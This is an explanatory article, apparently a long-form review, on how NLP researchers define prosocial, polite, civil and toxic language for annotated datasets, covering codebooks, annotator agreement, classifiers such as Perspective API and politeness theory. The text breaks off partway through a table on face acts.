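# Defining prosocial language for NLP datasets: how theories of politeness, civility and moral justification become annotation labels

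## Background: annotated datasets and the theories behind their labels

Prosocial language is language meant to help, support or respect other people, or language that readers judge likely to improve a conversation. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with text and speech, build prosocial language datasets from comments, posts or chatbot replies, each labelled with terms such as "respectful", "compassionate" or "toxic". Software trained on these labels can score more new text than any team of people could read. Platforms use the scores to decide which comments to hide and which to show first, and developers use them to shape how chatbots reply.

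Dataset builders often draw on social science to define their labels, in particular theories of politeness, of civility and of how people justify harm. In *Annotator in the Loop*, Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues (2024) list all three among the literature behind the Bridging Benchmark, a dataset of 11,973 news comments. It is named after "bridging attributes", qualities of a comment thought to help people understand each other across divides. Four of its labels mark such attributes (reasoning, curiosity, respect and compassion), and two mark comments that push people apart (alienation and moral outrage). The researchers had to adjust their theory-driven definitions to fit real comments.

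### How a comment becomes a label

Take an invented case. A city council has cleared a camp of homeless people from a park, the local newspaper has reported it, and a reader called Maria has objected in the comments. Another reader answers her:

> I do see your point, Maria, and thank you for putting it so kindly. But clearing the camp was the best thing anyone could have done for those people. A safe park is worth a few lost tents.

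Many builders start from Civil Comments, an archive of about 2 million comments from roughly 50 English-language news sites. According to the documentation of TensorFlow, a machine-learning software library, the commenting service behind the archive released it when the service closed in 2017, and Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, later added labels. Builders rarely sample at random. Because curious or compassionate comments are scarce, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues first scored the archive with an existing model and kept a larger share of the comments likely to have these qualities. *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?* (Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner, 2020), which compares six datasets, reports that several hate speech datasets began instead with a search for slurs. Such a search would miss the reply to Maria.

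Dataset builders must also say what they are looking for. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) describes the usual steps in social science. Researchers start with a concept, which is broad and open to dispute, and narrow it to a construct, an explicit account of the quality they want to measure. In the Bridging Benchmark, for example, the concept is respect, and the construct is regard, deference or courtesy towards views that differ from the author's own. Researchers then operationalise the construct by turning it into instructions for deciding which texts receive the label. The codebook contains these instructions, with definitions, rules and examples.

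Small differences in a codebook's wording can change the labels. According to slides on the website of Data Council, a series of data conferences, annotators of Civil Comments judged whether a comment was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to "make you leave a discussion". *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) defines toxicity in nearly the same words but replaces "you" with "someone", so an annotator applying that definition would have to guess how strangers would react instead of reporting their own reaction. Hartmann and colleagues found a wider gap in Perspective API, the free toxicity-scoring service that Jigsaw launched in 2017. Jigsaw's public definition required both rudeness and a likely departure from the discussion, whereas its annotation scheme required only one of them. An annotator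 who thought the reply to Maria was courteous, but would have closed the page in disgust, would therefore label it toxic under the scheme even though it did not meet the public definition.

The annotators who read the comment may be a handful of people whom the researchers train and meet every week, or anonymous crowd workers who each see a few texts. For Civil Comments, 3 to 10 people usually judged each comment, according to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*. They did not see the comment that each one replied to. That matters here because if Maria had written in a fury, "thank you for putting it so kindly" would be sarcasm. Researchers later collected new labels for nearly 10,000 of the comments from annotators who could see the earlier comment. Annotators may also label a span of words within the text. In *AustroTox* (2024), a dataset of Austrian German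 comments, they judged each comment as a whole and then marked the words that were vulgar or that named the target.

The same judgments can produce different labels, depending on how they are combined. If four of ten annotators call the reply toxic, Civil Comments stores the fraction, 0.4. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) converts such fractions to the majority view, which here would be "not toxic". *AustroTox*, which labels offensiveness instead, has a stricter rule. It counts a comment as non-offensive only if at least two annotators say so and at most half as many disagree, so a comment that six annotators call non-offensive and four call offensive would not qualify. Dataset builders usually publish a measure of how far the annotators agreed, often Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance.

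Finally, the builders train a classifier, a program that adjusts its internal settings until its outputs are close to the labels. It can then score new text. In VentureBeat's example, a comment that seven annotators in ten called toxic might get a score of 70%, meant as the chance that any given reader would also call it toxic. Scores can't always be interpreted this way. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* reports that when people were shown content Perspective had scored as 90% likely to be toxic, only half of them agreed. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw had normalised the scores against a collection that was half toxic, and few real comment sections have that balance. Whoever uses the classifier still has to choose the score above which a comment triggers some action.

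### What people do with the labels

Moderation is the oldest use, and it mostly relies on labels for bad speech. Jigsaw's Perspective handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, some of them from the comment systems of the *New York Times* and Vox Media. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service. The datasets behind Perspective are still in circulation, as are the findings of the many studies that relied on its scores.

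Platforms also need labels for good speech to decide which posts to rank higher. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) describes a field experiment in which 9,386 people used social media for six months under several ranking algorithms. One algorithm reordered posts and comments by how "bridging" they were, using experimental classifiers that Jigsaw had added to Perspective. Another replaced political content with posts that challenged stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans.

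Chatbot developers use the labels to choose between possible replies. For *ProSocialAlign* (2025), researchers paired each prompt with two safe responses and had other language models judge which was better on a given attribute: empathy, sensitivity, a non-judgmental tone, truthfulness or helpfulness. Toxicity scores have also played a large part in this work. Among 223 papers that used or tested Perspective, Hartmann and colleagues counted 29 that used it to filter training text for language models and 61 that used it to grade the models' output.

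### When a label misses its construct

A label has construct validity to the degree that it measures the quality it is named after. When validity is low, the label produces both false positives and false negatives.

Jigsaw's early tests scored the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic. Borkan and colleagues explain that a classifier tends to learn the simplest association that predicts its labels. Words such as "gay" and "muslim" name groups that people often attack, so the classifier learns to give comments containing them higher scores. A site that hides high-scoring comments would hide this plain self-description. If developers filter training text with the same classifier, the language model learns from fewer such sentences. Hartmann and colleagues warn that if developers then grade the model with that classifier too, they cannot detect what the filter removed.

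The opposite error could occur on a forum that moves comments up the page when they score high on respect. The reply to Maria opens with a concession and a thank-you and contains no swear words for a classifier to catch, so it could easily land at the top, above a blunter comment defending the people who lost their tents. This example is invented, but people who build datasets are familiar with politely worded hostility. TRAC, a collection of Facebook posts and one of the six datasets that Fortuna and colleagues compared, has a category for covert aggression, which its creators describe as often "packaged as (insincere) polite expressions". In *NLP-Based Review for Toxic Comment Detection Tailored to the Chinese Cyberspace*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found belittlement disguised as rationality on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site.

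### Politeness, civility and moral justification

In the tradition of the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, politeness is care for another person's face, the public self-image that someone claims in an interaction and wants others to respect. Requests, criticism and disagreement can threaten face, so speakers soften them with thanks, hedges, apologies or partial agreement. This is convenient for NLP because the softening is often visible in the wording.

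Civility, in the sense most relevant here, is respect for the norms that let people settle public questions together. Under these norms, others may speak, have the same rights, and keep their standing even if one dislikes them. The communication scholar Zizi Papacharissi distinguished civility from good manners, so a heated or even rude comment can still be civil. Many other authors use "incivility" to mean rudeness.

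Theories of moral justification try to explain how people do or support harm without thinking badly of themselves, which the psychologist Albert Bandura called moral disengagement. One way to do this is to present the harmful act as right, deserved or necessary. Some hate speech codebooks already include part of this idea. In HatEval, a dataset on hatred of immigrants and women, a message that justifies or legitimises aggression against women counts as aggressive, whatever its tone.

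These theories lead to different labels for the reply to Maria. An annotator with a politeness codebook would probably score it high, since the writer concedes Maria's point and thanks her before disagreeing. An annotator with a civility codebook would pass it but not rate it highly, because it argues about a public decision and denies nobody a say. An annotator looking for moral justification would flag it, because it presents the destruction of people's shelter as a favour and their losses as "a small price". All three labels can be correct, because politeness concerns how the writer treats Maria, civility how the writer treats the public debate, and moral justification how the writer treats a harmful act. An annotator labelling politeness would hardly consider the people from the camp, who have the most at stake, because the writer is not talking to them.

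A small change to the comment can change one judgement without changing the others. If the comment also said that people with no address should not speak at council meetings, it would become uncivil but remain polite to Maria. A different reply, "Bullshit. Those tents were people's homes," is impolite, but it does not attack a democratic norm or excuse harm.

### Toxic, offensive, abusive, uncivil

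*Toward Disambiguating the Definitions of Abusive, Offensive, Toxic, and Uncivil Comments* (Pachinger, Hanbury and colleagues, 2023) compares definitions from 23 papers and finds that they contradict one another. Fortuna and colleagues, for example, count toxicity as a type of offensive speech, while another paper counts offensive speech as a type of toxicity. One study defines "uncivil" by the norms of personal interaction and includes eye-rolling and exaggeration, while another applies the term to attacks on basic democratic principles. *AustroTox* uses "abusive", "offensive" and "toxic" interchangeably, on the grounds that there is no accepted distinction between them.

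Labels can also be inconsistent within a single dataset. In the Wikipedia comments that Jigsaw released for a public competition, "insult", "obscene" and "threat" are meant to be subtypes of "toxic", but Fortuna and colleagues found 301 comments labelled "insult", 317 labelled "obscene" and 22 labelled "threat" that were not labelled "toxic". Researchers are still trying to make labels more consistent, although a shared taxonomy cannot recover a distinction that the original annotators never drew. Hosseini Moghaddam (2025) merged the classifications of 18 datasets into one taxonomy with 5 categories and 17 dimensions, and Ren and colleagues use "toxicity" as the umbrella term.

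This confusion causes practical problems when a researcher uses a score for one construct to measure another. *Bubble reachers and uncivil discourse in polarized online public sphere* (2024), a study of Canada and Brazil, measures incivility with Perspective's toxicity scores because the two concepts overlap in theory. However, Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison in which Perspective's scores were a poor match for human judgements of political incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress. The best F1 at any threshold was 0.33, where a perfect tool would score 1. F1 combines the share of flagged tweets that were uncivil with the share of uncivil tweets that the tool flagged.

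## Deciding what "prosocial" is to mean

Social scientists first used "prosocial" as the opposite of "antisocial". In *Conversations Gone Alright*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2021) start from a psychological definition of prosocial behavior as voluntary actions "intended to help or benefit" other people. A comment doesn't show what its writer intended, so dataset builders have to define the word by something they can observe. Some count any comment that isn't toxic as prosocial. Others look at how the conversation turns out, at qualities of the comment itself, or at whether the comment upholds a social norm.

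Two datasets of "prosocial" language may have little in common. In *Measuring and Forecasting Conversation Incivility*, Yu, Arnold and colleagues (2024) trained separate classifiers for empathy, politeness, positiveness and conformity to norms, and ran them on Reddit posts. The correlation between any two of these labels was below 0.3, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they always rise together.

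### Counting whatever is not toxic

The easiest definition to apply counts a comment as prosocial if an existing toxicity classifier gives it a low score, so it needs no new labels. This is reasonable as a minimum standard. Bao and colleagues' annotators preferred comments that received no replies to comments that received mostly toxic ones.

Most comments are neither kind nor nasty, so defining "prosocial" as "not toxic" would label neutral remarks, such as one about the weather, as prosocial. Yu and colleagues studied about 124,000 posts in conversations that followed replies to hate speech, where one might expect strong feelings. Their classifiers marked about 20% of the posts as antisocial and about 20% as prosocial. The rest, more than half, were neither or no longer had any text.

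A chatbot can do harm by answering a toxic remark neutrally, because the person who made the remark could take the reply as approval. *ProsocialDialog* (Kim, Yu and colleagues, 2022) tested several chatbots on toxic remarks from Reddit. Instruct GPT-3, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, had the fewest replies classified as offensive (2.7%), but it disagreed with the remark only 3.3% of the time, and 90% of its replies were neutral. The researchers' own chatbot, Prost, disagreed far more often (38.7%), yet a classifier flagged 19.3% of its replies as offensive. They think the classifier was reacting to the words Prost repeated, since it tended to restate an ugly idea in order to reject it. Hartmann and colleagues cite a similar fault in Perspective, which labels people's answers to hate speech as hateful. The models tested are long out of date, but choosing replies by low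 toxicity alone still risks favoring a chatbot that doesn't object to toxic remarks.

### Judging a comment by what follows

Bao and colleagues asked whether a good conversation is more than one without abuse. They drew on the social psychology of helping to derive eight kinds of outcome that a program could detect in the replies to a comment. Some of the detectors are crude. The program finds gratitude by searching for phrases such as "thank you", laughter by searching for spellings of "haha" and "lol", and personal disclosure by counting comments with a first-person pronoun. To detect mentoring, the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish replies in Reddit's advice forums from replies elsewhere.

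They then tested these measures against human judgement. Their data were about 26 million Reddit conversations from 2017, each made up of a comment on a post and all the replies beneath it. Two trained annotators compared 2,388 pairs of conversations and chose the one with more prosocial behaviour. On the 300 pairs that both judged, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.78, which is high for such an abstract quality. The table shows how well the main measures matched the annotators' choices. A value of 1 would mean that the annotators always chose the conversation with the higher measure, and 0 would mean that there was no relation.

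| Outcome | What the program measured in the replies | Match with annotators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information sharing | Links to reference sites such as Wikipedia | 0.62 |
| | Replies classified as informative | 0.35 |
| Social cohesion | Turns in the longest exchange between two people | 0.62 |
| | Personal disclosure | 0.41 |
| Esteem enhancement | Total score from readers' votes | 0.55 |
| | Compliments | 0.54 |
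| | Average politeness | 0.03 (not significant) |
| Mentoring | Replies classified as advice | 0.40 |
| Absence of antisocial behaviour | Share of replies that were not toxic | 0.34 |
| Gratitude | Phrases of thanks | 0.32 |
| Fundraising and donating | Links to charities | 0.30 (not significant) |
| Social support | Average supportiveness | 0.05 (not significant) |

The absence of toxicity was somewhat related to what the annotators meant by prosocial, but several other measures were much closer. The result for politeness is more surprising, since earlier researchers had proposed it as a measure of prosocial behaviour. Bao and colleagues want that result confirmed with better classifiers before anyone relies on it.

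Another problem is that most of the measures that did well are counts, which grow with the number of replies. A long conversation has more room for links, compliments and jokes, and annotators asked which of two conversations contains more prosocial behaviour may favour the longer one for the same reason. But hostility can also make conversations longer. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2021 study of Twitter in which toxic conversations grew larger, wider and deeper than others. Yu and colleagues found that people returned to a conversation more often after receiving an antisocial post than after a prosocial one, although exchanges in which two people kept talking to each other contained more prosocial posts than antisocial ones. A platform that rewarded comments for starting long conversations would also need to check what people were saying in them.

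A site that must decide where to put a comment as soon as someone posts it also can't wait for the outcome, so Bao and colleagues tried to forecast it. They first combined their measures into a single score using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that captures the most variation in the data. This score accounted for 57% of the variation and matched the annotators' choices slightly better than any single measure, at 0.63. Models given only the post, the first comment and details such as the forum and the time explained about a quarter of the variation in the score. They did worst in forums for argument, such as r/changemyview and r/PoliticalDiscussion, where a ranking system might be most useful.

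In a second test, people and models saw two comments on the same post and had to pick the one that would lead to the more prosocial conversation. The best model was right 57.8% of the time and people 56.3%. The researchers describe this as a 24% improvement over people, but that figure compares their margins above the 50% expected from guessing. The test set had about 340 pairs, so the model got around five more right than people did. People's low accuracy matters more than the model's small lead. If readers can hardly tell from a comment how the conversation will go, the outcome depends largely on who happens to join it.

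### Labelling the comment's own qualities

If annotators label the comment itself, a site can use the label at once. Schmer-Galunder and colleagues call the Bridging Benchmark "prosocial" in the title of the published paper. In the benchmark, a comment shows curiosity if its author tries to clarify something or asks questions to understand a person or topic better. It shows compassion if its author identifies with other people's feelings or offers concern or support. An annotator can point to the words that justify either label. There is some evidence that such labels work for readers. In *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect* (2024), readers found comment sections more respectful, trustworthy and interesting when constructive and curious comments came first.

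Such scores can be misleading, though. As with toxicity in Civil Comments, Jigsaw's classifiers for these qualities are trained on the share of annotators who saw them, so a comment that everyone finds mildly curious scores higher than one that half of them find exceptionally curious. The classifiers may also favour a certain style of writing. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) ranked answers to questions about protest by seven of Jigsaw's attributes, including nuance, reasoning and compassion. The top answers were much longer and more substantial than those chosen by engagement or by approval across different groups. That suits a policy forum, but a short message of support such as "I'm so sorry, I'm here if you need me" would probably rank low.

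Chatbot researchers use similar lists. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a randomised study, counts a chatbot's reply as prosocial if it shows empathy, validates the user's feelings, or reminds the user of self-care or the value of human company, among other behaviours. In the text version of the chatbot, an average of 47% of messages showed empathy. The researchers suspect that so much supportive language may also make users more reliant on the chatbot. If so, replies that each count as prosocial could have a bad outcome together.

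One label per comment also doesn't record who receives the kindness, which was the problem with the courteous reply to Maria in the park example. Two datasets deal with this by labelling each target separately. *Directed Social Regard* (2026) has annotators score every person or group in a text on scales from harmful to helpful and from victimised to aided. *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text* (2026) has them rate, on a seven-level scale, the sociability that a sentence's author expresses towards a given target, and defines sociability as friendliness, generosity and helpfulness. Maria and the people from the camp could then have different scores. But the writer says that clearing the camp was good for "those people", so an annotator might still have to decide whether to score what the writer claims to be doing for them or what actually happened to them.

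### Siding with the people who need help

Some researchers label a comment by whose side its author takes rather than by its manner. D'Errico (2019), in *Online moral struggles in hosting immigrant's discourses*, collected 12,583 comments from the Facebook page of an Italian singer and divided them into "prosocial" and "proself" stances on hosting immigrants. The coding scheme drew on John Darley and Bibb Latané's account of when bystanders help in an emergency and on Bandura's theory of moral agency, which concerns how people regulate their conduct by moral standards. D'Errico sorted prosocial arguments by whether they focused on the recipients of help, the helping behaviour, its consequences, or people's agency, and separately coded how much anger each comment expressed.

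Many of the prosocial comments would not count as polite. Commenters who supported hosting immigrants used "words as weapons" when their opponents attacked them, and they were "cold" when they wrote about recipients and consequences. D'Errico also found that the two sides could hold a dialogue when anger was moderate, so filtering out every angry comment could remove some of these dialogues from a dataset. The scheme's weakness is that it builds a political position into the label. Someone who politely argues that a town has run out of beds could be labelled "proself", and a classifier trained on such labels might learn to detect opinions about immigration.

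The most recent definition is close to this one. In *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations*, Dencker, Karg and Enevoldsen (2026) labelled 7,388 comment-reply pairs in English and Danish. They call a text constructive if it implies a "prosocial attitude", meaning that it disapproves of hate or hostility, or sides with, shields or comforts a victim. Reasoned criticism also counts, but calling someone a racist without giving reasons does not. Annotators judged hate separately, so a comment that defends one group while degrading another can be both constructive and hateful. Jigsaw's classifiers also use the word "constructive", but for specific or well-reasoned points made "without disrespect or provocation", which would exclude such a comment. Dencker and colleagues' annotators found their definition hard to apply, with an alpha of 0.45 in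 English and 0.36 in Danish.

### Following social norms

A chatbot developer has to decide how the chatbot should reply when a user announces something cruel or dangerous, as well as how to recognise a good comment. For ProsocialDialog, Kim and colleagues defined prosocial behaviour as following social norms and benefiting others or society. They expressed the norms as rules of thumb, which are short statements such as "You should look out for others." The dataset contains 58,137 dialogues and 160,295 different rules.

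To make a dialogue, the researchers took a troubling situation from an older dataset, such as a parent's failure to get treatment for a sick child. GPT-3, a language model, turned it into a first-person statement and drafted the next two turns. A crowd worker then wrote a new rule of thumb or chose one or two from a list, which combined rules already attached to the situation with others generated by a model. For stereotypes, the researchers formed a rule by putting "It's wrong to think" before the offending belief. The worker then wrote a reply to guide the speaker towards the rule. Following research on how people take criticism, the guidelines favoured asking questions first, showing empathy and suggesting a better course of action. GPT-3 answered as the original speaker, and the exchange continued for up to six turns. Other workers checked for incoherent, accusatory or rude replies, and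 13.9% of the dialogues needed new annotation after the first check.

Workers also gave the problematic speaker's statements safety labels, which mark how the listener should respond. "Casual" means the listener can continue an ordinary conversation, "Needs Caution" means they should reply carefully, and "Needs Intervention" means they should seek help from a human, for instance in a medical emergency. Kim and colleagues chose this scheme because labelling a *topic* unsafe can shut out people who only want to talk about their own minority identity. Three people judged each statement, and their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.49. Where they disagreed, the final label could be "possibly" or "probably" needs caution.

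Canary, a program trained on the dataset, reads a conversation and produces a safety label and, where needed, a rule of thumb. A chatbot can then base its reply on that rule. When the researchers added Canary's rules to GPT-3's prompt, human judges chose the resulting replies as more prosocial two to three times as often as replies written without a rule. Generating a rule first made less difference for Prost, which had already learned from the dialogues. Judges preferred its replies in 17% of cases, preferred those of a version without rules in 13%, and saw no difference in the rest. The main advantage of explicit rules is that people can read them, dispute them and replace them without retraining the chatbot. Developers can now also ask for prosocial behaviour directly. In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026), a chatbot fine-tuned for prosocial replies and general-purpose models such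 as GPT-4o all received standard instructions to be prosocial, so part of the definition had moved from the dataset into the prompt.

The people who write the rules decide what counts as prosocial. Almost all of ProsocialDialog's workers lived in the United States, and most were white and leaned liberal. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a rule is not morally right just because many people agree with it, and that people have used dominant norms to justify oppressing minorities. They published the individual safety judgements so that averaging would not hide minority views, but a chatbot that applies these rules in another country may still offend people.

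An alternative is to learn the norms from each community. For *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values*, Goyal, Lambert and colleagues (2024) took 16,000 highly upvoted comments from 80 Reddit forums and had GPT-4o name up to three qualities that might explain each comment's popularity. This produced 64 values for 2016 and 72 for 2022. Existing measures of prosociality, including those of Bao and colleagues, failed to capture 82% of the values on average. This doesn't make the measures wrong, because GPT-4o listed humour for 42% of the comments, and a joke can be popular without helping anyone. The results do show that "prosocial" and "what this community likes" need separate labels, even if a forum's moderators want to encourage both.

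### Four verdicts on one exchange

Suppose Maria's comment about the park drew three answers. Paul replied courteously, thanking her and calling the clearance "the best thing anyone could have done for those people". Dana wrote, "Bullshit. Those tents were people's homes." Lee wrote, "The park reopens on Monday."

Paul got one reply: "Well said." Nobody answered Lee. Under Dana's comment, someone asked where the people from the camp had gone. A shelter volunteer explained and linked to a list of things the shelter needed. Maria thanked her, and a dozen people joined in.

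| Definition | Paul | Dana | Lee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not toxic | Prosocial | Not prosocial | Prosocial |
| Good outcome | Not prosocial | Prosocial | Not prosocial |
| Qualities of the comment | Prosocial | Not prosocial | Not prosocial |
| Follows social norms | Depends on the rule | Right message, wrong tone | Nothing to correct |

Each of the three comments gets opposite labels under the first two definitions. A toxicity classifier would probably flag Dana's comment for its swear word and pass the other two. Judged by outcome, only Dana's comment is prosocial, because it led to information, thanks and an offer of help. But she deserves little credit for that outcome, since the same words would have received a worse label if the volunteer had not been reading that evening.

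Paul's comment rates highest when annotators label the qualities of the comment itself. He shows respect for Maria's view and, on a generous reading, concern for the people in the camp. Dana asks no question, gives little reasoning and shows Maria's opponents no respect. Her compassion is easy to miss because she expresses it as anger. Lee's comment has none of these qualities, so annotators can use this definition to distinguish it from Paul's, which they cannot do with a toxicity score.

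If social norms define what is prosocial, the label depends on which rule the annotator applies. If the rule is "It's wrong to destroy people's homes", Paul's comment needs a careful reply. Dana raises the right objection, but ProsocialDialog's checkers would probably have sent it back because of its tone. If the rule is "Everyone should be able to use a park safely", Paul is defending the norm. Both rules are reasonable, and Maria and Paul were already disagreeing over them. A builder who uses this definition for political comments therefore has to take a side or record which rule each annotator applied.

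## Turning politeness theory into labels

Dataset builders who label a comment's own qualities can borrow a lot from politeness research. Linguists have been listing polite wordings since the 1970s, and a program can search for many of them. Most NLP work on the subject starts from Brown and Levinson's *Politeness* (1987), which reissued a long essay from 1978. But the theory explains how speakers choose their words, while annotators label how they read those words. Builders have handled this difference in different ways, so two datasets labelled for "politeness" may measure different things.

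### Face and the weight of a threat

Brown and Levinson took the idea of face from the sociologist Erving Goffman and divided it into positive face, the wish to have others approve of one's self-image, and negative face, the wish to act freely without others imposing. A face-threatening act goes against one of these wishes. A request threatens the hearer's negative face because it pressures them to do something, while criticism threatens their positive face. Speakers can also threaten their own face when they admit a fault by apologizing or acknowledge a debt by thanking someone.

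Suppose Maria wants someone to look over her letter to the city council tonight. She can ask outright ("Read this tonight"), which Brown and Levinson call bald on record. She can use positive politeness, which appeals to closeness or admiration ("You're so good at letters, help me with mine tonight"), or negative politeness, which plays down the imposition ("Sorry to ask, but could you possibly look at this tonight?"). She can go off record and only hint ("This is due tomorrow and I've no idea whether it makes sense"), which lets the hearer pretend not to understand. Her last option is to say nothing. The greater the threat to face, the further down this list a speaker is likely to go.

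Brown and Levinson express the weight of the threat as a sum:

W = D + P + R

D is the social distance between speaker and hearer, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is the size of the imposition as their culture ranks it. With invented scores from 1 to 5, Maria's request might come out like this:

| Hearer | D | P | R | W |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A close friend | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
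| A senior council official she has never met | 5 | 4 | 2 | 11 |

At a weight of 4, Maria can be blunt or chatty, but at 11 she would probably apologise and hedge, or give up the idea. The formula doesn't include cutoffs between strategies.

Very different situations can have the same weight. Asking the friend to lend her car for a week might score 1 + 1 + 5 = 7, and asking a passer-by for the time 5 + 1 + 1 = 7. *Derivative hypotheses*, a chapter of Brown and Levinson's book, points out that the wording reflects the estimated risk but need not show which of the three variables is responsible. Speakers can exploit this by treating a large favour as a small one, as in "Hey, Harry, how about lending me your new car!" Harry may take offence if he thinks the speaker is claiming a closeness or authority that doesn't exist. An annotator who sees only the sentence lacks Harry's knowledge of the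 relationship.

Other theorists wrote rules instead. In 1973 Robin Lakoff proposed three: don't impose, give options, and make the hearer feel good. Geoffrey Leech followed in 1983 with six maxims: tact, generosity, approbation (praise of others), modesty, agreement and sympathy. Rules like these are easier to put into instructions. Bar-Or, Regev and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Sociolinguistics-Based Framework for the Study of Politeness in Human-Computer Interaction*, wanted guidelines for polite software and preferred Lakoff's rules, partly because Brown and Levinson's theory looked harder to turn into design advice. However, the list of maxims has no obvious limit. According to Dimitrova-Galaczi, in *Issues in the Definition and Conceptualization of Politeness*, Brown and Levinson complained that a maxim for every regularity in language would mean an infinite number of them, and later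 researchers did add more. This is a serious fault in a theory of language, but it matters less to someone who needs a workable list for one website.

### Lay politeness and theoretical politeness

In 1992 the linguists Richard Watts, Sachiko Ide and Konrad Ehlich distinguished first-order politeness, what ordinary people mean when they call someone polite, from second-order politeness, the technical concept in a theory. In everyday use, "polite" is a judgement, usually praise, though it can also suggest that someone is being distant. Brown and Levinson treat politeness as a set of strategies for reducing threats to face, whether or not anyone would remark on them.

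Gino Eelen argued in 2001 that theorists had built everyday judgements about good and bad manners into the concepts that were supposed to explain those judgements. In *From Speech Acts to Lay Understandings of Politeness*, Ogiermann and Garcés-Conejos Blitvich count the work of Eelen, Sara Mills and Watts as the most systematic critique of politeness theory. Watts distinguished "politic" behaviour, which keeps relations in balance, from "polite" behaviour, which goes beyond that and improves the speaker's own image. On this view, "Could you pass the salt?" at a family dinner may be politic rather than polite, although it is a textbook example of negative politeness.

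Anyone who writes a politeness codebook has to choose between lay politeness and a theorist's technical concept, even if they have never heard of the dispute. If annotators give their own impressions, the labels record lay politeness, including where lay people disagree. Annotators who apply a theorist's definition will probably agree more often, but they may label things as polite that no ordinary reader would. A news site that wants its readers to feel respected needs their impressions, while a linguist explaining why people hedge needs the technical concept.

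### Asking annotators for an impression

Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues (2013), in *A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors*, chose lay politeness. Their dataset, the Stanford Politeness Corpus, contains about 409,000 requests that Wikipedia editors left on each other's talk pages or that users posted in comments on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Annotators labelled 10,957 of these requests. Each labelled request has exactly two sentences, and the second ends in a question mark.

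The annotators were crowd workers living in the United States. They read the requests in batches of 13, imagining that a co-worker had sent each one by email, and rated each on a slider from "very impolite" to "very polite". They received no definition of "polite". Five people judged each request. Since some people use the ends of a slider more often than others, the researchers standardized each annotator's scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before averaging the five.

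The annotators agreed far more than chance would predict, but mainly on the clear cases. The researchers sorted the requests by score into four equal groups and counted how often all five annotators had moved the slider to the same side of the middle. For Wikipedia, they did so for 62% of requests in the most impolite quarter and 51% in the most polite, but only 8% and 3% in the two quarters in between. The figures for Stack Exchange, in the same order, were 37%, 46%, 4% and 6%. So when a request scored just above zero, at least one annotator had nearly always leaned the other way.

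The researchers applied politeness theory only after annotators had scored the Wikipedia requests. They wrote rules to find 20 markers, most derived from Brown and Levinson's strategies, and checked the scores of the requests that contained them. The average score for all requests is 0.

| Marker | Example | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gratitude | "I really appreciate that you've done them" | 0.87 |
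| Deference | "Nice work so far on your rewrite" | 0.78 |
| "Please" inside the sentence | "Could you please say more" | 0.49 |
| "Could you" or "would you" | | 0.47 |
| Hedges | "I suggest we start with" | 0.14 |
| "Can you" or "will you" | | 0.09 |
| "Please" at the start | "Please do not remove warnings" | −0.30 |
| Direct start | "So can you retrieve it or not?" | −0.43 |

Most of these results fit the theory, but the two values for "please" were surprising. The word tends to accompany an indirect request when it appears inside a sentence, but at the start it usually introduces an order, which Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues suggest can make it seem insincere. A dataset builder who had used the theory's markers as labels would have counted both uses as polite. Researchers could use the annotators' impressions to correct the theory because the annotators' instructions did not draw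 on it.

The researchers then trained classifiers to tell the most polite quarter of requests from the most impolite quarter, which leaves out the hard cases. One version used only the individual words, and the other added the 20 markers. For comparison, they had three new annotators judge each request. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Trained on | Tested on | Words only | Words and markers | New annotators |
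| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia | Wikipedia | 79.8% | 83.8% | 86.7% |
| Stack Exchange | Stack Exchange | 74.5% | 78.2% | 80.9% |
| Wikipedia | Stack Exchange | 64.2% | 67.5% | 80.9% |
| Stack Exchange | Wikipedia | 72.2% | 75.4% | 86.7% |

The markers added three to four points of accuracy in every row. The gain was slightly smaller on an unfamiliar site, although one might expect the markers to help most there, since the topics change but the ways of softening a request should not. On Stack Exchange, the classifier trained on Wikipedia was about 11 points less accurate than the one trained on Stack Exchange. The researchers call their classifier effective across domains, but that seems too broad a claim to base on two sites where volunteers ask each other for small favours in English.

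The corpus does support the power term, P, in Brown and Levinson's formula. Wikipedia editors who later won election as administrators wrote more politely beforehand than those who lost. After the vote, the winners became less polite and the losers more polite. On Stack Overflow, Stack Exchange's programming site, people who had posted a question and needed an answer made politer requests than the people responding to them. These comparisons used the classifier's scores, but the researchers found the same patterns with human labels.

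### Labelling the act itself

Dutt, Joshi and Rosé (2020), in *Keeping Up Appearances*, objected that a model trained on ratings mainly learns overt markers of politeness and rudeness, and would miss the indirect ways people build up or attack someone's face. Their annotators therefore labelled what an utterance did to someone's face rather than how polite it sounded. An utterance can raise or threaten the positive or negative face of the speaker or the hearer, which makes eight possible "face acts".

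| Whose face | Raised by | Threatened by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hearer's positive face | Compliments, sympathy, agreement | Criticism, doubt, disagreement |
| Hearer's negative face | Making a request less of a burden | Making a request |
| Speaker's positive face | Claims to be good or credible | Confessions, self-criticism |
| Speaker's negative face | Refusing a request | Offering to help |

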